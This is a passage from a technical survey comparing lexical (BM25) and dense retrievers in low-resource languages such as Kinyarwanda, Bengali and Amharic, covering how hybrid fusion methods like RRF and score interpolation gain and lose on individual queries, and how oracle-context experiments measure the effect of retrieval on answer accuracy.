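| OpenAI large | 0.334 | 0.827 | 0.270 | 0.523 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.448 | 0.755 | 0.353 | 0.571 |
| Multilingual-E5 | 0.477 | 0.721 | 0.530 | 0.575 |
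| Voyage large | 0.723 | 0.824 | 0.667 | 0.521 |

All five encoders did better in English than in Kinyarwanda on the test questions, and OpenAI's model more than doubled its score. The subject and the information sought were the same in both languages, so most of the difference comes from the encoders' weakness in Kinyarwanda rather than from an unfamiliar domain or style of question. Translation errors probably lowered the English scores, so the true gap is probably even larger.

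The size of that drop is uncertain. On the development questions, Multilingual-E5 gained only 0.045 from translation and Voyage lost 0.146. The dataset has about 20 questions per topic, and the test topics do not appear in training. If that average holds in each split, the test set covers only about 16 topics and the development set about 10, so a retriever that handles one or two topics badly would lose several points.

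Nzeyimana and Rubungo's own retriever, KinyaColBERT, scored 0.891 on the Kinyarwanda test questions. It is a late-interaction model that first splits each word into a stem and affixes. It divides *bikoresho* ("tools") into *bi* and *koresho*, while the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older model, cuts it into four fragments. A standard ColBERT built on a Kinyarwanda-adapted multilingual BERT scored 0.629 after training on the same questions.

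Nzeyimana and Rubungo credit much of KinyaColBERT's success to how it handles words, but it also had other advantages. It has about twice as many parameters as the standard ColBERT, and its developers pretrained it for three weeks on Kinyarwanda text alone. When both models used 128-dimensional vectors, KinyaColBERT scored much higher on the test questions (0.787 to 0.629) but slightly lower on the development questions (0.776 to 0.789).

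They also did not test BM25. They already had a program that finds Kinyarwanda stems, so running BM25 on those stems would have been an easy and informative comparison.

### Farmers' questions in Bengali

Reza and colleagues found a different result in Bengali. They tested 900 queries on 2,882 passages, which a language model had written from 284 official farming publications. They also translated the queries and passages into English. The table gives Recall@10.

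| Queries and passages | BM25 | Gemini embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Both Bengali | 0.506 | 0.464 |
| Both English | 0.384 | 0.442 |
| English queries, Bengali passages | 0.004 | 0.425 |

The dense retriever did no worse in Bengali than in English, and only slightly worse when the query and passages were in different languages. This is consistent with Bengali having far more training text than Kinyarwanda. The encoders and questions differed, so a precise comparison isn't possible, but an encoder can evidently handle a language well even when that language has few labelled pairs.

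Other retrievers scored in the same range on the Bengali originals. BGE-M3 reached 0.487 in a late-interaction version and 0.408 in its ordinary dense version. Merging the BM25 and Gemini rankings with reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gave 0.539.

The averages hide much larger differences between types of query.

| Retriever | Farmers' questions (300) | Questions built from extracted facts (400) | Safety questions (200) |
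|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.523 | 0.478 | 0.539 |
| BGE-M3, late interaction | 0.210 | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Gemini, dense | 0.093 | 0.489 | 0.970 |

BM25's overall lead over Gemini depends on the mix of queries. If the three query types counted equally, Gemini would average 0.517 and BM25 0.513. For a service that received only questions like the farmers', BM25 would clearly be the better of the two.

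Reza and colleagues attribute Gemini's results entirely to language style. Farmers describe symptoms such as yellow leaves, while the passages name diseases. The safety questions contain product codes and variety names that also appear in the passages. This plausibly explains some of the gap, but not why BM25 did almost as well on the farmers' questions as on the safety ones. A word-matching method should also have done worse on the farmers' questions, because they share fewer words with their gold passages.

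One shared word may be enough for BM25 to find the right passage. In one example, a farmer asks what to do about chickpea plants whose leaves are turning yellow and drooping, and the gold passage is about chickpea diseases. The collection covers 915 crops, so matching on "chickpea" rules out most passages. A dense retriever may instead return passages about yellow leaves on other crops, much as dense retrievers confused rare names in English.

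The way researchers built the query set could also have contributed. Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) collected the farmers' questions for *KrishokChat* from field interviews, Facebook groups and a question-and-answer site. To find a gold passage for each question, they narrowed the collection by crop, symptom and category to a median of 5 to 15 candidates, and a person picked one. In the later study, three annotators mapped the questions to passages again, but if they tended to choose passages that named the same crop as the question, the labels would favour BM25.

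The study dropped 100 of the original 400 farmers' questions because those annotators could not agree on a passage for them. Several passages may well answer a vague question about yellow leaves, but only one counts as correct. The researchers built the extracted-fact questions from facts in the passages, so each of those questions had a natural target.

Recall is the safest measure to use from this study. BM25 put the gold passage first for 20.5% of queries, in the top five for 40.5% and in the top ten for 50.6%. With one gold passage per query, its mean reciprocal rank could be at most:

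0.205 + 0.200/2 + 0.101/6 + 0.494/11 ≈ 0.37

This assumes the best possible rank within each group, yet the paper reports 0.481. Its nDCG@10 scores for all five systems are also too high to be consistent with their recall figures. Either some queries had more than one gold passage or the two columns contain an error.

### Preparing text for word matching

BM25 does well in Amharic and Bengali, but not in every low-resource language. *Evaluating Multilingual Dense Embedding Models and a Sparse Model for Information Retrieval* reports an MRR of 0.40 for BM25 on Yoruba, compared with 0.62 for BGE-M3 and 0.59 for Multilingual-E5. Spelling may be part of the reason. Omotoso and colleagues note that writers use Yoruba tone marks inconsistently, so the same word can appear in several forms.

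Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval or Representation?*, measured how much such preparation matters. They used BM25 to search long documents in 15 languages for the page that answers a question, and changed only the text it received. They extracted the text with four programs, and for most languages they also tried tools such as stemmers or word splitters. With the best combination for each language, the right page was in the top five for 82.8% of questions on average, up from 73.9%.

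Japanese and Arabic account for over half of that 8.9-point gain. The other 13 languages gained 4.7 points on average. The table shows the percentage of questions with the right page in the top five.

| Language and extraction program | Basic word splitting | Language-specific processing |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, default program | 39.4 | 80.6 |
| Japanese, Ministral 3B | 39.8 | 85.5 |
| Arabic, default program | 20.7 | 22.6 |
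| Arabic, Mistral OCR 3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |

Fixing either text extraction or word analysis may appear useless until someone fixes the other. Japanese has no spaces between words, and finding the word boundaries roughly doubled BM25's score, while better extraction without word boundaries did almost nothing. In Arabic, the default program extracted the text so badly that analysing the words added only 2 points, compared with 9 when the text was better.

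The average gain is somewhat overstated, because Asenov and colleagues chose the best combination for each language by its score on the test questions. Their conclusion that better text explains most of dense retrieval's apparent lead also goes too far. BM25 with the improved text beat BGE-M3, which averaged 79.8%, but BGE-M3 was using the default text. When they gave both retrievers the improved text on a separate set of pages with figures, tables and text, each gained 11.6 points, so BGE-M3's lead stayed at 6.7 points.

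None of the 15 languages is especially short of text, and all have reasonably good software for processing words, but Amharic has less. Amharic attaches prepositions to the next word, so "in Afar" (a region of Ethiopia) is the single word በአፋር, which does not match አፋር ("Afar"). Mekonnen and colleagues did not use software to separate these prepositions, so BM25's Amharic scores are probably lower than they could be.

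Text preparation can also hide problems that would arise in a real system. The Bengali passages were clean, short summaries, each about one topic. A system that searched the original scanned manuals might do considerably worse with any retriever.

### When the settings are wrong

Google's Gemini embedding service lets users specify how a text will be used, for example as a search query, as a document or in a sentence-similarity comparison. When Reza and colleagues chose the sentence-similarity setting, Recall@10 in Bengali fell from 0.464 to 0.063. This drop was almost ten times the gap between Gemini and BM25. A user who made this mistake would get plausible-looking vectors and no error message.

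Smaller errors can change which retriever comes first. In the Amharic study, Harrier scored 0.619 on nDCG@10 with the instruction its developers recommend for queries and 0.545 without it. GTE scored 0.605, so leaving out the instruction would have put GTE ahead.

Passage length had a similar effect in Bengali. With a limit of 128 tokens, the late-interaction model lost the end of most passages and reached a Recall@10 of 0.376, below BGE-M3's dense score of 0.408. Raising the limit to 512 tokens lifted it to 0.487. (The paper's abstract says that passage length changed recall by a factor of seven, but these figures differ by a factor of only 1.3.)

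Settings might also explain why Qwen3-8B scored well below BGE-M3 on the farming passages in the same study, even though the two are nearly tied on MIRACL's Bengali questions. Qwen3-8B's Recall@10 on the farming passages was 0.241, Multilingual-E5's was 0.284, and BGE-M3's was 0.408. The developers of Qwen3 and E5 recommend adding an instruction or prefix to queries. Reza and colleagues ran all the encoders through the same code and describe no such additions, so the Qwen3-8B and Multilingual-E5 scores may be too low.

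Fine-tuning can also break part of a system that was working. BGE-M3 produces dense vectors, sparse word weights and token vectors for late interaction. Omotoso and colleagues trained only the dense vectors. In Yoruba, the MRR for late interaction rose from 0.831 to 0.908, but the MRR for sparse retrieval fell from 0.671 to 0.046. A system that combined dense and sparse results could get worse after this training, even though testing the dense vectors alone would show a large improvement.

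Translating a small sample into English can help identify the cause of a poor score. If a retriever does well on the translation but badly on the original, as OpenAI's model did with Kinyarwanda, it probably handles the language poorly. If it does badly on both, the settings are worth checking before anyone collects thousands of training pairs.

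## Combining lexical and dense retrieval

On the Bengali farming passages, BM25 did best on farmers' questions and a dense retriever did best on safety questions. A hybrid retriever runs both and merges their results, so it could in principle do well on both kinds of question. In English tests, merging usually raises the average score when the two retrievers are about equally good. But it also lowers the scores of many individual queries, and if one retriever is much weaker, the merged ranking can be worse than the stronger retriever's alone.

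### Two ways to merge rankings

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) uses only each passage's position in each list:

RRF(p) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(p))

The sum runs over the lists that contain passage p, and k is a constant, usually 60. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher merged rankings from several search systems this way in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, and consistently got better results than any single system.

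Score interpolation uses the scores themselves:

S(p) = α · D(p) + (1 − α) · B(p)

D and B are the dense and BM25 scores, and α is the weight on the dense score. BM25 scores have no upper limit, while cosine similarities cannot exceed 1, so the system first rescales the scores in each list. The usual method is min-max normalisation, (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which gives the top passage 1 and the bottom passage 0. A passage missing from one list usually gets a score of 0 for that list.

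Suppose that for one query the BM25 scores run from 6 to 18 and the cosines from 0.50 to 0.80.

| Passage | BM25 rank and score | Dense rank and cosine | RRF, k = 60 | Interpolation, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st, 18.0 | Not in list | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Q | 60th, 7.2 | 60th, 0.56 | 2/120 = 0.0167 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 |
| R | Not in list | 8th, 0.74 | 1/68 = 0.0147 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

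The two methods put these passages in opposite orders. RRF ranks Q higher because it appears in both lists, even though neither retriever ranked it highly. With k = 60, any passage in the top 61 of both lists beats every passage that appears in only one. A smaller k gives more weight to high ranks. With k = 5, P would beat any passage that is below seventh place in both lists.

With a dense weight of 0.7, interpolation favors passages that dense retrieval finds. A passage that only BM25 finds can score at most 0.3, so it ranks below every dense result with a cosine above about 0.43. A system can avoid this cap by computing the passage's actual dense score instead of counting it as zero.

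### Ranks or scores

In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) argue for interpolation. They merged results from BM25 and the small dense encoder MiniLM on nine English collections, filling in missing scores as just described. Interpolation had a higher nDCG than RRF on all nine, by 0.015 to 0.032. Recall differed by at most 0.011, so the choice of method mostly affected the order of the results.

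Their explanation is that RRF ignores the gaps between scores, so a passage gets the same credit for first place whether it leads by a wide or narrow margin. To test this, they replaced the ranks in RRF with smooth approximations, so that passages with nearly equal scores got nearly equal ranks. With k = 60, this raised nDCG on all nine collections.

Bruch and colleagues' main comparison somewhat favoured interpolation, because they tuned its weight on three of the collections but left RRF at its default. Lowering RRF's constant k to 5 improved its scores on eight collections, though it still trailed interpolation on all nine. Tuning a separate constant for each retriever on the same three collections raised RRF's score on MS MARCO from 0.425 to 0.451, but lowered it from 0.721 to 0.649 on FEVER, an unfamiliar fact-checking collection.

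To separate the effect of the weights from that of the scores, Chauhan and Agarwal gave RRF the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights as interpolation and tested it on five collections where the dense retriever was clearly stronger. The weighting closed between 25% and 73% of the gap between RRF and interpolation, so the scores account for only about half of interpolation's advantage on these collections.

The choice of normalisation mostly changes which weight is best. Bruch and colleagues use a version of min-max that replaces the lowest observed score with the lowest possible one, which is −1 for a cosine and 0 for BM25. In the example above, this divides the cosines by 1.8 and the BM25 scores by 18, whereas ordinary min-max divides them by 0.3 and 12. Both versions also subtract a constant, but that doesn't change the order. Their recommended weight of 0.8 makes one unit of cosine worth (0.8/1.8)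 / (0.2/18) = 40 units of BM25. Ordinary min-max gives the same ratio at a weight of 0.5. A weight copied from a system that normalises differently can therefore balance the two scores quite differently.

RRF is the better choice when scores are missing or hard to compare. Some search services return only an ordered list. Even when scores are available, one unusual passage can distort them. If one BM25 score is 60 and the rest lie between 10 and 14, min-max normalization squeezes all the others into the range from 0 to 0.08, but RRF would be unaffected.

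Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2024), in *Know When to Fuse*, found a less extreme mismatch in French legal search. After min-max normalisation, a score of 0.35 was about average for their dense retriever but in the top 5% for BM25. Replacing each score with its percentile removed the mismatch but did not beat the ordinary methods.

RRF is also convenient because it has no weight to tune. Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed software documentation in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain all either recommend RRF or offer no other fusion method. OpenSearch defaults to averaging normalised scores, and Weaviate switched from rank fusion to score fusion after its own tests.

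### Gains and losses on individual queries

Combining lexical and dense retrieval can raise the average score while making results worse for many queries. Chauhan and Agarwal counted these queries on seven BEIR collections, using BM25 and the encoder BGE-small. The table compares each hybrid with dense retrieval alone, starting with the collections where BM25 and the dense retriever are closest.

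| Collection | Dense lead over BM25 | Dense alone | Interpolation (0.7) | Queries lower / higher | RRF | Queries lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.010 | 0.666 | 0.717 | 14% / 72% | 0.801 | 26% / 70% |
| NFCorpus | 0.012 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 18% / 33% | 0.357 | 24% / 38% |
| SciDocs | 0.039 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 21% / 26% | 0.195 | 28% / 30% |
| SciFact | 0.055 | 0.720 | 0.731 | 10% / 15% | 0.715 | 15% / 18% |
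| Quora | 0.099 | 0.888 | 0.900 | 8% / 12% | 0.869 | 16% / 13% |
| FiQA | 0.149 | 0.385 | 0.409 | 15% / 23% | 0.367 | 30% / 27% |
| ArguAna | 0.181 | 0.595 | 0.603 | 19% / 22% | 0.555 | 33% / 24% |

Interpolation raises the average score on all seven collections, by 0.008 to 0.051, but it lowers the scores of 8% to 21% of queries. On FiQA, for example, it raises the scores of 23.1% of queries by an average of 0.166 and lowers those of 14.7% by an average of 0.100, so the average over all queries rises by about 0.024.

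Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the losses matter. Chauhan and Agarwal also ran a test that counts each loss six times as heavily as an equal gain. By that standard, interpolation was significantly worse than dense retrieval alone on six of the seven collections. This weighting might be reasonable for a service that gives medical advice but not for a general search engine.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) beats dense retrieval only on TREC-COVID and NFCorpus, where the lexical and dense retrievers are about equally strong. Its results get worse almost steadily as the dense retriever's lead over the lexical one grows, because RRF gives both ranked lists equal weight.

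The TREC-COVID result calls for some caution because the collection has only 50 queries and BGE-small ran without its recommended query instruction. When Chauhan and Agarwal replaced BGE-small with the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, RRF scored 0.873 on this collection, below the 0.892 that Qwen3 scored alone. RRF's largest gain therefore depended partly on BGE-small being weak in this setup.

Most of the losses come from reordering. Interpolation's average Recall@10 was at least as high as the dense retriever's on every collection, and only 1% to 7% of queries lost a relevant document from the top ten. A RAG system that puts ten passages in its prompt would usually include the right one, while a system that uses only three would be more likely to miss it. Chauhan and Agarwal did not test generated answers.

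### Four groups of queries

To find where the losses occur, Chauhan and Agarwal sorted the queries by which retrievers had at least one relevant document in their top ten. Each cell below gives the group's share of queries, followed by how often interpolation hurt or helped. Interpolation "hurt" a query if it scored below the better of the two retrievers on that query, which is a stricter standard than comparing it with dense retrieval alone.

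| Collection | Both succeed | Only dense succeeds | Only BM25 succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 76%, hurt 12% | 9%, hurt 61% | 5%, hurt 94% | 9%, helped 0% |
| FiQA | 42%, hurt 22% | 23%, hurt 38% | 6%, hurt 90% | 30%, helped 4% |
| NFCorpus | 63%, hurt 45% | 7%, hurt 62% | 7%, hurt 95% | 24%, helped 0% |
| ArguAna | 65%, hurt 23% | 20%, hurt 56% | 5%, hurt 87% | 10%, helped 9% |
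| SciDocs | 43%, hurt 44% | 17%, hurt 65% | 7%, hurt 94% | 34%, helped 2% |
| TREC-COVID | 100%, hurt 48% | None | None | None |
| Quora | 92%, hurt 10% | 6%, hurt 47% | 1%, hurt 88% | 1%, helped 4% |

When only BM25 succeeds, interpolation does worse than BM25 alone on 87% to 95% of queries. In these cases, as with passage P, the 0.7 weight pushes BM25's correct result below a series of wrong ones from the dense retriever. Interpolation can't do worse than dense retrieval alone on these queries, because the dense retriever scores zero on them.

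When only the dense retriever succeeds, BM25 supplies the wrong passages. For 38% to 65% of these queries, interpolation gives worse results than dense retrieval alone.

Interpolation is less likely to hurt a query when both retrievers succeed on it, but there are so many of these queries that they often make up most of those hurt. On NFCorpus, interpolation hurts 39 of every 100 queries, and both retrievers succeed on about 28 of those 39. Better handling of queries on which the retrievers disagree would not prevent these losses.

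When neither retriever succeeds, merging the two lists can only help. A relevant passage at rank 15 in both lists has an RRF score of 2/75, or about 0.027, which is higher than the score of any passage that appears in only one list. It can move into the top ten if the passages above it differ between the lists. But this is rare, and interpolation helped at most 9% of the queries in this group.

### Trying to avoid the losses

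A stronger encoder does not solve the problem. Chauhan and Agarwal repeated the test with five encoders. The table shows average scores over the seven collections, on which BM25 alone averages 0.463. The last column gives the share of queries on which interpolation did worse than the better of the two retrievers, as a range across collections.

| Encoder | Dense alone | Interpolation (0.7) | RRF | Queries hurt by interpolation |
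|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.485 | 0.513 | 0.531 | 14–66% |
| BGE-small | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.551 | 13–48% |
| BGE-base | 0.548 | 0.568 | 0.559 | 18–44% |
| BGE-large | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.561 | 17–60% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.566 | 14–43% |

With Qwen3, the best encoder in the test, interpolating with BM25 barely improves average quality and still makes many individual rankings worse. Interpolation adds 0.028 to MiniLM's average score but only 0.003 to Qwen3's, and on ArguAna it lowers Qwen3's score from 0.674 to 0.638. RRF helps MiniLM most, because MiniLM and BM25 are the most evenly matched pair, but it lowers Qwen3's average score by 0.032. TREC-COVID raises the RRF averages considerably.

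Improving the lexical retriever had little effect either. Chauhan and Agarwal replaced BM25 with SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever, which beat BM25 by an average of 0.057 when each ran alone. The gap shrank to 0.005 when each was interpolated with BGE-small. One likely reason is that SPLADE, also a trained model, finds more of the same documents as the dense retriever than BM25 does. Interpolation also hurt a larger share of queries with SPLADE than with BM25 on five of the seven collections.

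A reranker can repair many of the losses from interpolation, but it creates others. Chauhan and Agarwal took the top 30 documents from each method and reordered them with a cross-encoder. On SciFact, interpolation had scored below dense retrieval on 30 of the 300 queries. Reranking fixed 27 of these, but on 17 other queries the reranked interpolation results scored below the reranked dense results. On ArguAna, the reranker lowered the dense score from 0.595 to 0.479, because it ranks relevant-looking documents highly and the task is to find counterarguments.

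After reranking, candidates from interpolation and from dense retrieval alone gave nearly the same results. The average scores differed by at most 0.011 on six collections and by 0.018 on TREC-COVID. These figures are for one reranker and 30 candidates, and a longer list might give different results. On a desktop computer, BM25 added 1 to 4 milliseconds per query, while the reranker added about 1.6 seconds.

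If a system could predict which queries merging would hurt, it could merge the lists only when that helps. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to predict this from 17 features, such as query length, word rarity and the gap between the top two scores. They tested how often it rated a random query that merging hurt as riskier than a random one that it didn't. The classifier was right 63% of the time on average when trained and tested on the same collection, but 59% on a collection it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. On NFCorpus it did no better than chance.

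The features failed to transfer because their meaning changed between datasets. A large gap between the dense retriever's first and second results usually meant that merging was safe, but on TREC-COVID it meant the opposite. When Chauhan and Agarwal used similar predictions to choose between merging and dense retrieval for each query, they never got better results than by interpolating on every query. They suggest that having a language model judge the top results might work better, but they did not test this.

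### When one retriever is much weaker

*Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "weakest link" problem, in which one weak component can lower the quality of the combined results. In two of its tests, merging BM25 and a dense retriever with RRF scored lower than the better retriever alone. On Touché-2020, BM25 scored 0.650, the dense retriever 0.390, and the merged results 0.604. On Chinese news questions, the dense retriever scored 0.543, BM25 0.222, and the merged results 0.440.

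Reordering the merged results with a late-interaction model raised the Chinese score to 0.624, well above dense retrieval alone, but the Touché-2020 score reached only 0.618. BM25 probably contributed little to the Chinese gain, since replacing it with learned sparse retrieval gave almost the same score, 0.622.

The balance between two retrievers can change when one gets more training. Louis and colleagues tested this on questions about Belgian law, using a collection of 27,942 French-language articles. They trained a French dense retriever on machine-translated web queries, then trained it further on about 1,500 legal questions. The table gives Recall@10 on their development questions.

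| Method | Before legal training | After legal training |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Dense alone | 0.184 | 0.595 |
| RRF | 0.262 | 0.485 |
| Interpolation, equal weights | 0.268 | 0.398 |
| Interpolation, tuned weight | 0.276 | 0.619 |

Before the dense retriever was trained on legal data, all three hybrids beat both BM25 and the dense retriever alone. After the training, RRF and equal weights lost much of the dense retriever's improvement. A tuned weight still gave a small gain, so BM25 still added some useful information.

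The same pattern held more broadly. Louis and colleagues tried 88 combinations of retrievers and merging methods. Before legal training, 72 combinations outperformed each of their individual retrievers. After it, only 27 did, and 23 of those used tuned weights.

On the separate test questions, the hybrids' gains before legal training also depended on the metric. The best hybrid raised Recall@10 from BM25's 0.367 to 0.407, but BM25 alone scored higher on R-precision, which is the share of relevant articles in the top R results, where R is the number of relevant articles for the question.

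In *DiffRetriever*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal within a single model. DiffRetriever is built on a diffusion language model, which can fill in several blanks at once instead of writing one word after another. The prompt contains an instruction to represent a text in a few words, with blanks for those words. The model's internal vectors at the blanks serve as dense representations, and its predicted words, with their scores, serve as a sparse one. The hybrid score weights the two equally.

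The table compares two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Scores are MRR@10 on MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 on seven BEIR collections.

| Test and model | Dense, before | Sparse, before | Hybrid, before | Dense, after | Sparse, after | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Dream | 0.192 | 0.165 | **0.218** | **0.433** | 0.349 | 0.411 |
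| MS MARCO, LLaDA | 0.192 | 0.223 | **0.248** | **0.427** | 0.348 | 0.408 |
| BEIR, Dream | 0.427 | 0.376 | **0.476** | **0.671** | 0.537 | 0.647 |
| BEIR, LLaDA | 0.497 | 0.451 | **0.539** | **0.645** | 0.523 | 0.626 |

Before fine-tuning, the hybrid of lexical and dense scoring does best in every comparison. After fine-tuning, dense scoring alone usually does better, even on BEIR subjects that the fine-tuning did not cover. The main exception is HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. On that dataset, Dream's hybrid scores 0.705, compared with 0.683 for dense scoring.

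Fine-tuning improved dense retrieval more than sparse retrieval, so weighting them equally no longer worked well. A higher dense weight might have kept the hybrid ahead, as it did in the French study. The result also does not show how BM25 would perform in place of DiffRetriever's sparse scores, which come from the same model as its dense scores and may therefore share many of their mistakes.

### Choosing a weight

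Chauhan and Agarwal tested whether a weight for combining lexical and dense retrieval, chosen on some collections, works on another. For each collection, they picked the weight that did best on the other six, which was always 0.6 or 0.7. Its nDCG@10 was at most 0.014 lower than that of the collection's own best weight, except on TREC-COVID, where it was 0.031 lower. With the weight picked this way, between 11% and 25% of queries scored lower than they did with dense retrieval alone.

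They recommend a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 when the dense retriever is clearly better, and RRF or a weight near 0.5 when the two perform about equally. They suggest comparing the retrievers on 200 to 400 labelled queries to find out which case applies. Bruch and colleagues found that a small sample is enough to choose the weight, because there is only one number to set. Their weight settled with less than 5% of each collection's training queries.

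Changing the weight on dense retrieval can raise the average score while making results worse than dense retrieval alone for more queries. On TREC-COVID, lowering the dense weight from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the average from 0.717 to 0.748, but the share of queries that scored below dense retrieval alone also rose, from 14% to 26%.

### What to expect in low-resource languages

Chauhan and Agarwal tested only English, so their per-query results may not carry over to low-resource languages. If they do, merging should help most where BM25 and the dense retriever are about equally good and fail on different queries. Amharic looks like a good candidate when the dense retriever has had no Amharic retrieval training, since BM25 came close to the best multilingual encoder in that setting. BM25 should add much less where the dense retriever has a large lead, as Qwen3-8B does on MIRACL.

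The hybrid results from other languages and domains mostly fit this account. RRF beat both its components in Bengali, interpolation improved all five dense retrievers on patents, and the early MIRACL hybrid beat both its components in 16 of 18 languages.

For Yoruba, BM25 and the dense retriever scored almost the same on MIRACL, yet the hybrid scored lower than either. Similar average scores therefore don't guarantee that combining two retrievers will help. The two may have failed on the same questions, or a high-scoring wrong result from one may have displaced a correct result from the other, but the averages don't show which happened.

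A dense weight of 0.7 is a risky default in a language the encoder handles poorly, because it comes from English tests in which the encoders were at least as good as BM25. A service that receives mostly questions like those of the Bengali farmers should give BM25 the larger weight. Dense retrieval should get the larger weight for the safety questions. A weight chosen on a mixture of the two kinds of question would suit neither very well.

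Developers should also choose the weight again after fine-tuning. An Amharic encoder fine-tuned on Amharic pairs, like the French legal retriever, beats BM25 by much more than it did before fine-tuning. A hybrid that still uses RRF or equal weights could lose much of that improvement.

BM25 should add little when the query and the passages are in different scripts. If no query word matches, BM25 returns an empty list and merging leaves the dense order unchanged. An accidental match, such as a number or a brand name in Latin letters, is worse. Under RRF, the passage BM25 ranks first scores 1/61 even if the dense retriever has not found it, the same as a dense first place with no BM25 match. A few such matches could fill up to half of the top ten with irrelevant passages. Interpolation with a weight of 0.7 on the dense score would limit each of these passages to a score of 0.3.

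If a good translation system exists, translating the passages could make BM25 useful again. On the Chinese, Persian and Russian news, translation brought BM25 level with several dense retrievers, and merging results tends to help when the retrievers perform about equally well.

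## Experiments that supply the correct passage

Ranking scores measure how often a retriever finds the right passage, but not how many answers go wrong when it fails. Experimenters can measure this effect by asking a model the same questions twice, once with the passages that a real retriever returned and once with the correct, or "gold", passages in the prompt. The second condition is known as oracle context. The gap between the two results is how much imperfect retrieval lowers the model's score.

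The oracle score also shows how much the model loses for reasons other than retrieval, and this loss can be large when answers are long. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) reports that answers written from oracle passages covered only 62% to 65% of the relevant sub-questions, while human-written summaries covered over 90%.

### From hits to correct answers

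Call it a hit when the prompt contains the gold passage and a miss when it doesn't. Then:

P(correct) = P(hit) × P(correct given hit) + P(miss) × P(correct given miss)

In the Amharic study by Alemneh and colleagues, EmbeddingGemma had a Recall@10 of 0.621 without Amharic training, and the Amharic ColBERT had 0.930. Each query has one gold passage, so these figures are also the hit rates for a prompt with ten passages. Suppose a language model answers correctly 85% of the time after a hit and 15% of the time after a miss:

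EmbeddingGemma: 0.621 × 0.85 + 0.379 × 0.15 ≈ 0.58

Amharic ColBERT: 0.930 × 0.85 + 0.070 × 0.15 ≈ 0.80

The better retriever raises recall by 31 points and accuracy by about 22. Each added point of recall raises accuracy by 0.70 points because the model's accuracy is 70 points higher after a hit than after a miss. If the model could answer 60% of questions correctly after a miss, the same improvement in recall would raise accuracy by only 8 points.

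The 85% and 15% are invented for illustration. Alemneh and colleagues did not generate any answers, and the real rates could be quite different. The rates may also vary by language, because a model that reads Amharic poorly will make more mistakes even when given the correct passage. They may vary by retriever too, because retrievers differ in which questions they miss and which passages they return when they miss.

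Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, defines a separate metric, Acc|Hit@K, for accuracy on questions where the top K results include the gold passage. It differs slightly from oracle accuracy because the questions on which a retriever succeeds may be easier than average, and the gold passage comes with other passages that can distract the model.

### Measured rates after a hit and after a miss

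von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, estimated these rates for 27 combinations of retriever, language model and English dataset. They counted a hit only if the retriever found every gold passage. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.5 9B, calculated from their estimates. FEVER asks whether a claim is true, HotpotQA needs two passages per question, and a refusal to answer counts as not correct.

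| Dataset | Retriever | Hit rate | Correct after a hit | Correct after a miss | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BM25 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Dense | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| FEVER | Hybrid (RRF) | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Dense | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| HotpotQA | Hybrid (RRF) | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
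| Natural Questions | BM25 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | Dense | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Natural Questions | Hybrid (RRF) | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Accuracy after a hit and accuracy after a miss both change with the retriever. On FEVER, the hybrid retriever's hit rate was 5 points higher than the dense retriever's. If the two accuracy rates had stayed fixed, overall accuracy would have risen by about 2 points, but it rose by 9. Most of the gain came from questions on which the hybrid still missed. The model declined to answer 46% of the questions the dense retriever missed but only 27% of those the hybrid missed, and on FEVER even a guess is right about half the time.

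On HotpotQA, more than half of the model's correct answers came when the retriever had missed at least one of the two gold passages. In some of these cases it found the other one, which may have been enough. The model may also have known the answer already, or a retrieved passage not labelled as gold may have contained it.

Unlabelled passages matter in other languages too. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) notes that the labelled Wikipedia page may be missing from a language's own Wikipedia for about 99% of questions, but this does not make them unanswerable. Searching Wikipedias in several languages raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by about 15 points for both Arabic and Korean questions.

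### Pictures and culture in 42 languages

In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) ran the oracle comparison on the widest range of languages. They tested 11 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, drawn from two benchmarks. CVQA has more than 10,000 questions about local culture in 31 languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Kinyarwanda and Sinhala. WorldCuisines has 60,000 questions about food in 30 languages and dialects. The models answered with no passages, with oracle context, or with five passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles.

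On CVQA, the models scored 94% to 99% with oracle context and 62% to 74% with mmE5, the better of two retrievers that search with both the image and the question. The paper's summary gives the latter range as 64% to 74% for the largest models. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality is the main bottleneck.

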